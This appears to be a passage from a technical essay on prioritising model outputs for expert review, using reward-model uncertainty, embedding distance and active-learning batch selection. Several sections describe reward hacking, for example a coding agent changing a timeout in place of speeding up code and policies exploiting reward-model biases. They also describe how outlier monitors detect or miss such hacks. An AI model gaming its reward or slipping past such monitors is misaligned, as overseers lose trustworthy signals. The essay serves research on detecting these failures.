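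Even so, if one pair in 20 had translated responses and the rest were in English, about 94 per cent of the model's errors would be on the English pairs.

In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, gradually increasing the share of words affected. The model was most overconfident slightly outside its training data, when few words in the responses were changed, because accuracy fell faster than confidence. When many words were changed, confidence fell as well, and calibration was better than on the original summaries. The results for translated text resembled those with about 15 per cent of the words changed.

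The researchers acknowledge that random edits do not resemble anything a policy would write. When most of the words have been replaced, the originally preferred summary may no longer be the better one, so low accuracy does not necessarily mean the reward model is wrong. If the pattern does hold for real outputs, starting a review queue with the most distant ones would be a problem because experts would first see comparisons where the reward model's confidence is already low and would reach its high-confidence mistakes later.

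### Why the energy score misses overrated outputs

LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect the translated text with the energy score, which they adapted from image classifiers. For two responses with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, it is

$$S = -\log\left(e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}\right)$$

A higher score is meant to indicate less familiar text. The score's AUROC was 0.73 for translated responses, 0.63 for translated prompts and 0.77 when both were translated. It needs only the rewards, which helps because developers do not always release a reward model's training data.

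In a classifier, each number in the energy score's formula measures how closely an image resembles one of the known classes, so low numbers throughout suggest an unfamiliar image. In a reward model, the numbers are rewards, which measure quality. A pair of responses with rewards of 1 and 0 has an energy score of −1.3. If a flaw in the reward model raises the first reward to 6, the score falls to −6.0 and the pair looks more familiar. Two bad responses with rewards of −3 and −4 have a score of 2.7 and look unfamiliar, even if the training data are full of similar responses.

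The energy score also depends on a constant offset in each prompt's rewards, which preference training does not determine. Adding 5 to every reward for a prompt lowers the score by 5 without changing any preference. The score may have picked out the translated summaries only because the model gave them low rewards. It is poorly suited to finding overrated outputs, because their high rewards place them among the last to review.

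### Distance and accuracy in newer reward models

The most relevant recent test is by Xu and colleagues, who trained a model based on Llama 3.1 8B on 6,766 human comparisons. Given a prompt and two responses, the model predicts the gap between the responses' rewards. Their uncertainty score is computed by applying a fixed set of random wave functions to the embedding of the whole input, then using the resulting values in a formula much like the bound. With suitable settings, it can give a high score to a pair in the empty space between two groups, which the linear version cannot do.

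When the pairs in two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, were sorted into ten groups by uncertainty, the reward model's accuracy fell as uncertainty rose on both. The trend was far too consistent to be due to chance. Uncertainty was also higher on the benchmarks than on data similar to the training set.

They then tested something close to a review queue, with the language model DeepSeek-R1 in place of the experts. DeepSeek-R1 took over either the pairs with the highest uncertainty or the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The table gives the accuracy of the combined system.

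| Benchmark | Share of pairs sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6 | 88.2 |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |

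Accuracy was 92.3 per cent on RewardBench and 88.1 per cent on RM-Bench when every pair was sent to the judge. Sending the most uncertain 9 per cent of pairs on RewardBench achieved more than a third of the possible improvement, while sending random pairs achieved almost none.

The uncertain pairs took longer to judge, which suggests that they were harder as well as less familiar. For a quarter of RewardBench, the whole run took 540 seconds with uncertain pairs and 361 with random ones. Selecting uncertain pairs still did better for the same amount of time, since random selection covered 42.5 per cent of the benchmark in 541 seconds but scored only 89.1 per cent. Experts would probably also take longer on uncertain pairs, so hours are a better unit for a review budget than the number of pairs.

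Some of the advantage may come from differences between subjects. On RM-Bench, the model alone got 91 per cent of the safety pairs right, 60 per cent of the mathematics pairs and 54 per cent of the coding pairs. Sending the most uncertain 44 per cent to the judge raised accuracy to 84 per cent in mathematics and 78 per cent in coding, but hardly changed it in safety. As with the summarisation results, a score could produce these gains just by separating the subjects, without separating right from wrong predictions within any of them.

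Other recent comparisons find the relationship useful but unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) tested several standard uncertainty methods by keeping the least uncertain half of the samples. Rewards were generally more accurate for that half than for a random half, but the improvement varied between datasets and measures.

*RewardUQ* compared the Bayesian linear method with three others, two based on ensembles and one on randomly switching off parts of a network. It scored each method by how often its confident predictions were right or wrong. The linear method did best in most settings, but an ensemble did better when the training data came from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. The linear method also did much better with embeddings from a language model already trained to score responses than with those from a general one. This fits the theory,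 since a bound that assumes a linear reward needs embeddings in which the reward is at least roughly linear. Gains shrank as models got larger, which the paper attributes to larger models being more overconfident.

Current benchmarks therefore give the third premise some support, at least for comparisons and on average. The evidence is weaker for ranking single outputs on one task, which is what most review queues need. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports a small result in the other direction. Its reward models disagreed most about the policy whose outputs were closest to the centre of their training data, though the experiment compared only three policies.

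### Errors close to the training data

A preference shared by raters can make a reward model misjudge even the most ordinary outputs. Suppose raters favour longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing, and the training data contain thousands of long and short answers of every quality. The reward model will overrate padded refund letters even though each one is close to many training examples. If raters also prefer text that resembles what they are used to reading, the most typical outputs will get the most inflated rewards. Error would then fall as distance from the training data increased, and reviewers who started with the most novel outputs would find fewer overrated ones than if they had reviewed a random sample.

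Style seems to affect the reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench, which presents the same answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. In the benchmark's easy pairs the style favours the better answer, in the normal pairs the styles match, and in the hard pairs the style favours the worse answer. Xu and colleagues' model was right about 87.2 per cent of the easy pairs and 44.9 per cent of the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. The last two columns show how much of the judge's possible improvement the system achieved by sending it 44 per cent of all pairs.

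| Pairs | Model alone | Judge alone | Improvement achieved with uncertain pairs | Improvement achieved with random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.2 | 94.0 | 94% | 56% |
| Normal | 72.0 | 91.3 | 77% | 48% |
| Hard | 44.9 | 78.9 | 60% | 42% |

Selecting by uncertainty beat random selection in every row, but its lead was smallest where style misled the model. We would expect this if some of the errors arose because the model had learned from its training data to score elaborate answers higher, since such errors can occur on outputs close to that data.

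A bias that comes from a gap in the data is easier to detect than one that raters share. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) added "Sure" to the start of every preferred response in a helpfulness dataset as a misleading cue. They then tested reward models on pairs in which the worse response began with "Sure". An ordinary reward model was less accurate on these pairs than one with rewards calibrated against typical responses to the same prompt.

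Half of the training responses begin with "Sure", but none of those is a bad answer. If the embedding represents both the opening word and the quality of the answer, a distance that accounts for their correlation can flag a bad answer that begins with "Sure", as it flagged the mismatched prompt and response in the earlier example. It could not flag the padded refund letters, because the training data already contain long answers that are bad.

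Some reward models overrate both familiar and unfamiliar material. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) studied a model that scores partial solutions to problems with images. Its scores were too high on average, both on data like its training set and on a collection of geometry problems left out of training. Distance from the training data cannot predict the part of an error that is the same on all data.

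Training can also leave errors uncorrected when two responses have similar embeddings. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, analysed how much each comparison changes a reward model. For the weights in its last layer, the size of the change is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}\right)\lVert h_w - h_l \rVert$$

where $d$ is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and $h_w$ and $h_l$ are their embeddings. The first factor is large when the model has ranked the pair wrongly, as it should be. The second depends only on how far apart the two embeddings are.

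Suppose the model ranks a correct proof one point below a false one, and their embeddings are 0.5 apart. Training on this pair changes the model by 0.73 × 0.5, or about 0.37. Suppose the model also correctly ranks a polite refusal two points above a harmful answer, and their embeddings are 10 apart. Training on that pair changes the model by 0.12 × 10, or about 1.2. The correctly ranked pair therefore changes the model about three times as much as the misranked one. More passes through the data could eventually correct the ranking of the proofs, but reward models often train for only one to three passes.

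Xie and colleagues found that the reasoning pairs in RewardBench had the most similar embeddings and produced the weakest updates to the reward model. When they rescaled each comparison to offset the distance between its two embeddings, accuracy on reasoning improved by more than 5 per cent in some cases. This suggests that weak learning from similar pairs caused some of the errors.

Whether distance can reveal the problem depends on how a team measures it. A matrix built from single responses counts both proofs in full, so another proof like them looks familiar. A matrix built from the differences between paired responses gives the pair of proofs a weight of 0.25 and the refusal pair a weight of 100, which reflects how little the model has learned about what separates a correct proof from a false one. To use this second matrix, the team would have to score the difference between two responses,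 but a review queue usually has only one response to each prompt. The team could create the second by changing one detail in an expert-approved output to make it wrong, then check whether the reward falls.

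## Whether reward-hacked outputs appear as outliers during training

Most of the tests of reward models so far used outputs that nobody had optimised against the reward model. Training a policy changes the question, because the policy starts to write more of whatever the reward model overrates. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, the policy that scores best is

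$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reward model overrates one style of refund letter by 3 points and scores everything else equally, and the starting model writes that style once in 1,000 outputs. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy writes it 2 per cent of the time, and with $\beta = 0.5$, 29 per cent.

Reward hacking can make a familiar kind of output common without producing anything new. If a reference set of 10,000 outputs from the starting model includes ten of that kind, a nearest-neighbour novelty score with a small $k$ will be low for new examples.

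Training can also lead a policy to produce outputs that the starting model almost never wrote. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that more data from the starting model does not make the reward model accurate on these outputs if it is too simple to match human preferences everywhere. Suppose people like answers better as they grow to 200 words and less after that, but the starting model writes only 50 to 150 words. A linear reward model will learn to score longer answers higher, however many comparisons it trains on. The policy may then write 400-word answers, which the reward model scores far too high. In this example the hacked outputs would stand out, because no answer in the reward model's training data was that long.

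### A reward model with a bottleneck

The main evidence that hacked outputs are outliers comes from Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. Their reward model has an information bottleneck, which limits how much it can retain about each output. An encoder turns the prompt and response into a mean and a variance for each of 128 or 256 numbers. The model draws a random value for each number, and a small network computes the reward from those values. Training maximises

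$$\log P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) - c\,(K_w + K_l)$$

where $K_w$ and $K_l$ measure how far the encoder's distributions for the two responses are from standard bell curves, and $c$ is a weight, usually 0.1. A number that ignores the response has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and it costs nothing. One with a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.1 adds 2.7 to $K$, or 0.27 after weighting, so the encoder should keep it only if it improves the predicted preferences by at least that much.

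The test for hacking has four steps:

1. Encode the outputs of the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and compute their mean and covariance matrix.
2. Encode each output of the policy in training, and compute its squared Mahalanobis distance from that mean.
3. Flag the output if fewer than 1 per cent of the earlier outputs should be that far away. If those outputs follow a Gaussian distribution, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution. With 128 numbers, the average is 128 and the threshold is about 168.
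4. Compute the share of outputs flagged, and treat a rise in that share as an alarm.

Miao and colleagues tested this on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used GPT-4 to label which of the trained policies' outputs were hacked. In plots for all fifteen datasets, the hacked outputs are far from the starting model's outputs, while the trained policies' other outputs are close to the starting model's. The share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. The researchers also used that share to decide when to stop training a policy against an ordinary reward model. According to GPT-4's judgements, this policy beat one trained with the usual penalty.

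Whether hacked outputs appeared as outliers depended on both the representation and the distance measure. In the ordinary reward model's representation, outliers were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to hacked outputs. In a comparison using Llama 2 7B and one dataset, hacked and normal outputs overlapped heavily under Euclidean distance, and cosine distance was close to zero for nearly all outputs. Mahalanobis distance, which scales by variance, separated the two groups, which suggests that hacked outputs deviated in directions where normal outputs hardly vary. Li and colleagues found the opposite with image classifiers, where scaling by variance made detection worse.

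The researchers also passed the encoded outputs through a further mapping that made hacked ones easier to distinguish, and they used a distance filter to remove extreme outputs so that the rest would be closer to Gaussian. If the filter removes some of the starting model's unusual but acceptable outputs, later outputs like them may trigger the test, so the real false-alarm rate could be above 1 per cent.

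The encoded values are likely to move somewhat even when training goes well, because the reward depends only on them and a policy cannot score far above the starting model without changing them. If the reward were a weighted sum of these values, an output that scored $z$ standard deviations above the starting model's average would have a squared distance of at least $z^2$, whether it was a real improvement or a hack. Distance is a weak signal of a high score when there are many values. With 128 values, an output that scores 5 standard deviations above average and is otherwise typical has an expected squared distance of 152, and it crosses the threshold only about one time in six. The hacked outputs in the plots must have been unusual in other ways too.

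### From an alarm to a review queue

The labels partly explain why the hacked outputs stood out. Miao and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to mark a response as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. One such response answered a question about soil for cacti and then explained how to move a succulent outdoors. Outputs like these would look unusual in many representations. Policies trained with the ordinary reward model also wrote much longer outputs than those trained with the bottleneck, so ranking by length might find many of the same failures. A concise, confident and wrong answer meets none of the three criteria, and the experiment does not show whether such answers would be outliers.

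The paper also gives no precision, recall or AUROC for individual outputs. It reports only plots and the outlier share over a whole training run, which is not enough to tell how well the score would select outputs for review. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 outputs are hacked and the test flags 3,000. If the flagged outputs include every hacked one, a random 200 of them will contain about 133 hacks. If the test instead flags 3,000 outputs because training changed their style, regardless of quality, a random 200 of them will contain about 40, the same as a random 200 of all outputs. The outlier share is 30 per cent in both cases. The plots suggest the first case is closer, at least for the failures GPT-4 was used to detect.

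The alarm becomes harder to interpret once developers train against it. Miao and colleagues also subtracted a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance from the reward, which under simplifying assumptions amounts to using the lowest reward that the earlier error bound allows. On prompts testing harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred Llama 2 7B trained with this penalty in 39 per cent of comparisons, and the same model trained without it in 16 per cent. On prompts about helpfulness, the figures were 28 and 24 per cent. The penalised policy also had a low share of outliers, but that is weak evidence of less hacking, because the penalty directly discourages outliers, and GPT-4's preferences are better evidence. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with any monitoring during reinforcement learning, and favours signals that are hard for a policy to manipulate.

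### Hacking close to the training data

*Pessimism's Paradox*, a workshop paper by Sahoo and colleagues, appears to support the opposite conclusion. They trained three versions of Qwen3-14B on preference data, each with a different penalty for moving away from the original model. They then trained each version further on school mathematics problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward, and compared that score with the share of correct answers. The version with the strongest penalty might seem least likely to hack, because its outputs should start closest to the reward models' training data.

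| Strength of penalty | Hacking damage | Distance from reward-model data | Disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | about 0.175 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | in between | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | about 0.163 | 2.09 |

The policy with the strongest penalty did the most damage and was also the closest to the training data. At face value, this means a review queue ordered from most to least distant would have put that policy's outputs last.

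The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. Three settings have only six possible orders, so a perfect match with a predicted order would happen by chance one time in six. The researchers measured the cosine distance to a single average of the training data, which is not very informative if the data fall into separate groups. They also measured it before the mathematics training began, so it describes where each policy started and not the hacked outputs. The measurements also contradict the statement in the paper's introduction and conclusion that a strong penalty pushes outputs away from the reward models' training data.

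The damage measure also has problems. It divides the reward-model score and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the second ratio from the first, and adds up only the positive gaps. For most of training the gap was negative, which by this definition means that accuracy had improved more than the reward, but the paper interprets it as the reward overestimating performance. In the version with the weakest penalty, the gap fell as low as −3 million. The formula would produce such a figure if no answers were correct in the first evaluation and 36 per cent were correct in a later one, because it would then divide by a number close to zero.

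The paper gives a reason to test the assumption that a policy close to the training data is safe, but it does not refute Miao and colleagues.

A policy's outputs can also change during training without the reward becoming less accurate, so a change is not itself evidence of hacking. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a reward with an answer key on 25,600 answers that a small policy gave during a 100-step training run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's actual accuracy throughout, and longer answers did not receive higher rewards. The run was short and its questions had definite answers, so this result may not extend to preferences about prose.

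### Unusual outputs that are not hacks

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models on the same preferences and treated disagreement between them as an indirect sign that an output was out-of-distribution. They measured how this disagreement correlated with quality, using a larger reward model instead of human judges. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary outputs and −0.70 on outputs from a policy trained specifically to fool one of the two reward models.

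Disagreement between the two models was therefore almost unrelated to quality among ordinary outputs but strongly related to it among extreme ones. The correlation among extreme outputs is probably higher than a team would see, because the researchers trained the policy to earn a high score from one model and a very low score from the other. Part of the correlation therefore reflects the second model's ability to recognise bad writing.

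The extreme outputs were strange enough that a novelty score would probably catch many of them. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. One of Nvidia's reward models did not penalize gibberish in the middle of a long text, and another gave surprisingly high scores to text without punctuation. Human judges agreed that 79 to 100 per cent of the attacks had succeeded, depending on the reward model.

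Outputs from ordinary over-optimisation were much less strange. Bukharin and colleagues also trained a policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. They counted an output as a clear failure if the reward model scored it above average and the stand-in judge scored it nearly two standard deviations or more below average. Only 1 to 3 per cent of the over-optimised policy's outputs met that test, compared with more than 90 per cent of the adversarial policy's. Many of the rest were good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting. A novelty score based on the starting model's outputs could fail to distinguish these quirks from hacks, and experts would then spend their time reviewing harmless answers.

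### Hacks that resemble normal work

A policy trained on human preferences can also learn to write answers that seem good to people. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a study of "unintended sophistry", in which training exploited biases in human evaluation and made a policy's performance look better than it was. Like the padded refund letters, such answers could lie close to the reward model's training data. They need not be repetitive, evasive or off-topic.

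Coding agents can hack a reward through a long series of ordinary steps. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces a collection of 517 coding session records, 249 of them without hacks. In one example, the agent changes a timeout setting to meet the user's requirements instead of making the code faster. A language model wrote the sessions, with instructions to make each hack emerge gradually and require careful thought to detect. The harmless sessions were designed to resemble the hacked ones, and software engineers checked the collection.

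GPT-5.2, the best model tested, had a detection score of 45 per cent when it judged one session at a time and 63 per cent when it compared several sessions and looked for the odd ones. The score is an F1 score averaged over hacked and harmless sessions. Newer models may do better. Models were much worse at detecting hacks that depended on the meaning of the task than hacks visible in the code's form, whereas people did well on both.

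The researchers did not test embedding distances, but the results suggest that such distances would work poorly on hacks that look like routine edits, such as a changed timeout that counts as a hack only because of what the user wanted. Comparing sessions with each other worked better when more of them were harmless, so a team whose policy may hack often should also compare new sessions with ones from before training.

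A team that already has examples of hacks could train a classifier on them. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) takes this approach with two versions of a model, one fine-tuned on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. Sparse autoencoders extract features from both versions, and a classifier learns to tell the versions apart by these features. Such a classifier does not depend on hacks being unusual, but it may miss kinds of hacks missing from its training examples.

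### Correcting the reward model as outputs drift

Developers can also try to keep the reward model accurate as the policy moves. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* does this without collecting new labels. It pauses training at intervals and retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to those the current policy $\pi$ is more likely to write:

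$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}$$

If the current policy is twice as likely as the starting model to write each of the two responses, the comparison counts four times as much. After each pause, the penalty keeps the policy close to its most recent version rather than to the starting model.

The table shows how often a larger reward model, in place of human judges, preferred the policy's response to the dataset's reference response.

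| Policy and task | Ordinary training (%) | With retrained reward models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Pythia 1B, short chat | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, short chat | 66.1 | 69.5 |

The gains are clear for summaries and small for chat, but the new weights may not be the main cause. In a separate test on summaries, with a single run of each method, ordinary training reached 59.6 per cent and the full method 71.7 per cent. Changing only the penalty's reference point, without retraining the reward model, reached 67.5 per cent, about two-thirds of the improvement. The researchers also flattened the weights heavily to keep them stable, mainly by raising them to the power of 0.001, which reduces a weight of a million to 1.014.

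Reweighting also works only if the original comparisons include the kind of output the reward model needs to judge. If none of them includes a database query, reweighting can't teach the reward model to judge one, and the team would need new labels on the current policy's outputs.

Bukharin and colleagues look for the reward model's mistakes before the policy learns to exploit them. They pair about 1,000 successful attacks with ordinary responses, mark the ordinary ones as preferred, and retrain the reward model with these pairs added to its data. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Policies could then train for about three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. The process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

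No person labels the new pairs. Instead, the method assumes that an output is bad if one reward model scores it highly and another scores it very low. It therefore misses any output that both models overrate. If both models were trained on ratings from people who liked padded refund letters, the method would not flag the padding, and someone would have to read the letters to find it.

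## Choosing a batch: coverage or representativeness

A novelty score rates each output separately, so a team that picks the 200 highest-scoring outputs can end up with a poor batch. Suppose the assistant has just started writing a new kind of database query, and 150 of the 200 outputs are nearly identical examples of it. An expert who has read five of them will learn little from the other 145. The remaining 50 outputs might be isolated oddities, such as replies that break off mid-word. Zhang, Strubell and Hovy (2022), in *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing*, warn that scoring items individually can produce a biased sample and select outliers.

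Methods that choose a batch as a whole come mostly from active learning with images. Some aim for coverage, meaning that every output should be close to a reviewed one. Others aim for representativeness and choose from the dense, typical parts of the pool.

The choice can matter a lot, as in this small example. Suppose each embedding is a single number and there are 97 outputs: 50 at 0, 45 at 10, one at 30 and one at −20. Experts have already read one of the outputs at 0 and have time to read two more.

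### Farthest-first selection

Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, choose the batch that brings the worst-covered item as close as possible to a labelled one. If $R$ is the set of reviewed outputs, $B$ is a batch of at most $b$ outputs and $d$ is the distance between embeddings, the objective is

$$\min_{|B| \le b} \; \max_i \; \min_{j \in R \cup B} d(x_i, x_j)$$

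Mathematicians call this the k-centre problem. No known method solves it exactly and quickly for every large pool, but a simple procedure comes close:

1. Compute the distance from each unreviewed output to the nearest reviewed one.
2. Add the output with the greatest distance to the batch.
3. Count that output as reviewed, update the distances, and repeat until the batch is full.

The first pick is the output with the highest nearest-neighbour novelty score for $k = 1$. The method differs from taking the 200 highest scores only because the distances change after each pick. This prevents near-duplicates, because once one of the 150 queries is in the batch, the other 149 are close to it. The greatest remaining distance is never more than twice the smallest possible for a batch of that size.

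On the line, this procedure picks the output at 30 and then the one at −20. The greatest remaining distance is 10, and no other pair of picks would make it smaller. But 45 outputs, nearly half the pool, still have no reviewed output nearby.

Sener and Savarese justify the objective with a bound. If a classifier makes no errors on its labelled images and its loss changes smoothly from one image to the next, its average loss over the pool is at most a constant times the greatest distance, plus a term that shrinks as the pool grows. A new label therefore lowers the bound only if it reduces the greatest distance. However, the bound treats every item as if it were as far from a label as the farthest item is. The actual average loss depends much more on the 45 outputs at 10 than on the two single ones.

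A more robust version can leave a fixed number of outliers uncovered. Allowing one outlier changes the best batch on the line to one output at 10 and one of the single outputs. Every output except the other single one is then at distance 0 from the batch. Sener and Savarese allowed one outlier per 10,000 unlabelled images, which would be too few for a weekly queue of 10,000 outputs with dozens of oddities.

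### Coverage within a fixed radius

Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens*, reverse the problem. Their method, ProbCover, fixes a radius $\delta$ and maximises the share of the pool that lies within that radius of a labelled item:

$$\max_{|B| = b} \; \frac{1}{n} \left| \left\{ i : \min_{j \in R \cup B} d(x_i, x_j) \le \delta \right\} \right|$$

The procedure repeatedly picks the output with the most uncovered outputs within the radius and marks those as covered. It achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible coverage.

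With a radius of 1, the reviewed output at 0 already covers its whole group. An output at 10 would cover 45 more outputs, while each single output would cover only itself, so the first pick is at 10 and the second is either of the single outputs. Yehuda and colleagues show the same contrast in a demonstration with 600 points and five picks, where farthest-first selection takes only outliers and ProbCover takes points from dense regions.

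They also derive a bound that is easy to apply to a review queue. Suppose a team gives every unread output the verdict of the nearest reviewed one. Then

$$\text{error rate} \le (1 - \text{coverage}) + (1 - \text{purity})$$

where purity is the share of outputs whose neighbours within the radius all deserve the same verdict as they do. With 90 per cent coverage and 95 per cent purity, at most 15 per cent of the verdicts are wrong. A wider radius raises coverage but lowers purity. Farthest-first selection minimises the same bound in another way, by insisting on full coverage and making the radius as small as possible. That is practical only with a large budget, since covering everything with a few labels takes a radius so wide that purity collapses.

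The bound is of little use when errors are rare. If 3 per cent of outputs are wrong, a team that approved everything unread would have an error rate of 3 per cent, well below 15 per cent, while catching no errors. Agreement between neighbours can also mislead. At that error rate, two outputs picked at random have the same verdict 94 per cent of the time, so neighbours would agree about that often even if the embedding contained no information about errors. A better check is whether the neighbours of known errors are wrong more than 3 per cent of the time. The proofs about square roots might not pass this check, because a false proof can lie next to a correct one.

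Both methods also depend on the distance measure. *Fermat ProbCover* (Bhusal, Do and colleagues, 2026) replaces straight-line distance with the shortest path through other data points, where each step counts as its length raised to a power. With a power of 3, ten steps of length 1 through a dense region add up to 10, while one jump of length 10 across a gap counts as 1,000. A long chain of slightly different refund letters would then count as one neighbourhood that excludes a query on the far side of a gap. This version beat several other methods on most of the eight classification datasets tested.

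### Typical outputs from separate clusters

Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, select typical items directly. They define the typicality of an item as the inverse of its average distance to its $K$ nearest neighbours, usually with $K = 20$:

$$\text{typicality}(x) = \left( \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lVert x - x_{(i)} \rVert \right)^{-1}$$

Typicality is the reciprocal of a nearest-neighbour novelty score, except that the neighbours come from the whole pool and not just the reviewed outputs. If outputs within a group on the line are about 0.1 apart, their typicality is about 10. Each single output has a typicality of 0.05 because its nearest neighbours are 20 away.

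The most typical items, like the most novel ones, tend to be near-copies of one another, so taking the highest typicality scores would also fail. On the line, both picks could come from the group at 0, which experts have already sampled. The researchers' method, TypiClust, divides the pool into as many clusters as there will be labeled items after the batch. It then takes the most typical item from each of the largest clusters that have no labeled items yet.

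On the line, that means three clusters. Standard k-means puts the output at −20 in a cluster by itself, the 50 outputs at 0 in another, and the 45 at 10 in the third with the one at 30. TypiClust picks an output at 10 and then the one at −20.

### Partial credit for nearby outputs

ProbCover treats an output just inside the radius as fully covered and one just outside it as not covered. On the line, with a radius of 9.9, the first pick comes from the group at 10. With a radius of 10.1, the output at 0 covers that group, so both picks go to the single outputs. Bae, Noh and Sutherland (2024), in *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning*, found that ProbCover's results were very sensitive to the radius and that its rule for choosing the radius often failed.

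They replace the radius with a similarity $k(x, x')$ that falls gradually with distance, and define generalised coverage as the average similarity between an item and the most similar labelled one:

$$C_k(R \cup B) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j \in R \cup B} k(x_i, x_j)$$

If the similarity is 1 inside a radius and 0 outside, this objective is the same as ProbCover's. MaxHerding usually uses a bell curve instead, $k = e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$, and at each step selects the output that raises the total similarity most. With a width $\sigma$ of 10, the outputs at 10 have a similarity of 0.61 to the reviewed output at 0. Reviewing one of them raises the total similarity by about 18, and reviewing the output at 30 raises it by about 1. Changing the width to 9.9 or 10.1 barely alters these figures.

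The table compares the batches, using a radius of 1 for ProbCover and a width of 10 for MaxHerding.

| Method | Two picks | Outputs within 1 unit of a reviewed one | Greatest distance to a reviewed output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two highest novelty scores | 30 and −20 | 52 of 97 | 10 |
| Farthest-first | 30 and −20 | 52 of 97 | 10 |
| ProbCover | 10, then 30 or −20 | 96 of 97 | 20 |
| TypiClust | 10 and −20 | 96 of 97 | 20 |
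| MaxHerding | 10, then 30 or −20 | 96 of 97 | 20 |

Farthest-first selection and novelty ranking choose the same outputs here only because the single outputs are far apart. If there were three outputs at 30, novelty ranking would choose two of them, while farthest-first selection would still choose one at 30 and one at −20.

### Finding bad outputs and training a reward model

The right batch for finding bad outputs depends on what the team does after finding one. Suppose each of the two single outputs has a 40 per cent chance of being bad. The 45 outputs at 10 have a 10 per cent chance of all being bad, and otherwise they are all fine. Reading both single outputs finds 0.8 bad outputs on average, while reading one of them and one from the group finds 0.5. If the team can act only on outputs that experts have read, reading both single outputs is better.

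If the team withdraws the whole group after finding one bad output in it, it catches 4.9 bad outputs on average with the second batch. It should then read the single outputs first only if a bad one does more than about 11 times as much harm as a bad output in the group. So a team that fears rare disasters has a reason to prefer farthest-first selection, and one that can recall or correct similar outputs has a reason to prefer fixed-radius coverage.

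Near-duplicates don't lower the average number of errors in a batch. If 200 near-copies have a 10 per cent chance of all being bad and are otherwise all fine, the experts find 20 bad outputs on average, the same as with 200 unrelated outputs that each have a 10 per cent chance of being bad. But with the near-copies, the experts would find nothing nine times out of ten, and checking one would have been enough to judge the rest. Splitting the week's 200 outputs into five daily batches would let each day's verdicts guide the next day's picks.

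A reward model's errors matter most on the kinds of output the policy produces most often. In the line example, a wrong score for the group at 10 affects 45 outputs and a wrong score at 30 affects one, which favours fixed-radius coverage or typical outputs. The exception is a rare kind of output that the reward model overrates, such as the refund letter style, because training can make it common. Before training a policy, a team could therefore add a few rare outputs that the reward model scores highly to a batch that otherwise covers the dense groups.

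Sener and Savarese gave one selection method the true labels of a whole image collection and had it select images in proportion to the classifier's actual loss. This method would be close to ideal for catching errors, but it did worse than random selection at choosing training data. They attribute this to similar images in the same batch, and their plots show that the selected images left large areas of the embedding space without labels.

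### How the number of labels changes the choice

For training, the best rule also depends on how many labels there will be. Hacohen and colleagues explain this with a model in which the data have an easy region and a hard one, and the learner treats them separately. In their example, 80 per cent of the data are easy, the error in the easy region after $m_1$ labels there is $e^{-m_1}$, and the hard region needs ten times as many labels for the same error. The total error is

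$$0.8\,e^{-m_1} + 0.2\,e^{-0.1 m_2}$$

where $m_2$ is the number of labels in the hard region. Suppose the team has $m$ labels in all, chosen at random, so that $m_1 = 0.8m$ and $m_2 = 0.2m$. When $m$ is 1, a little more labelling in the easy region reduces the error at a rate of 0.36 per label, compared with 0.02 in the hard region. When $m$ is 10, the rates are 0.0003 and 0.016. The advantage switches at about 4.7 labels. The numbers are artificial, but the researchers prove that a switch occurs whenever the error falls quickly enough, and they argue that the easy region corresponds to the most typical items.

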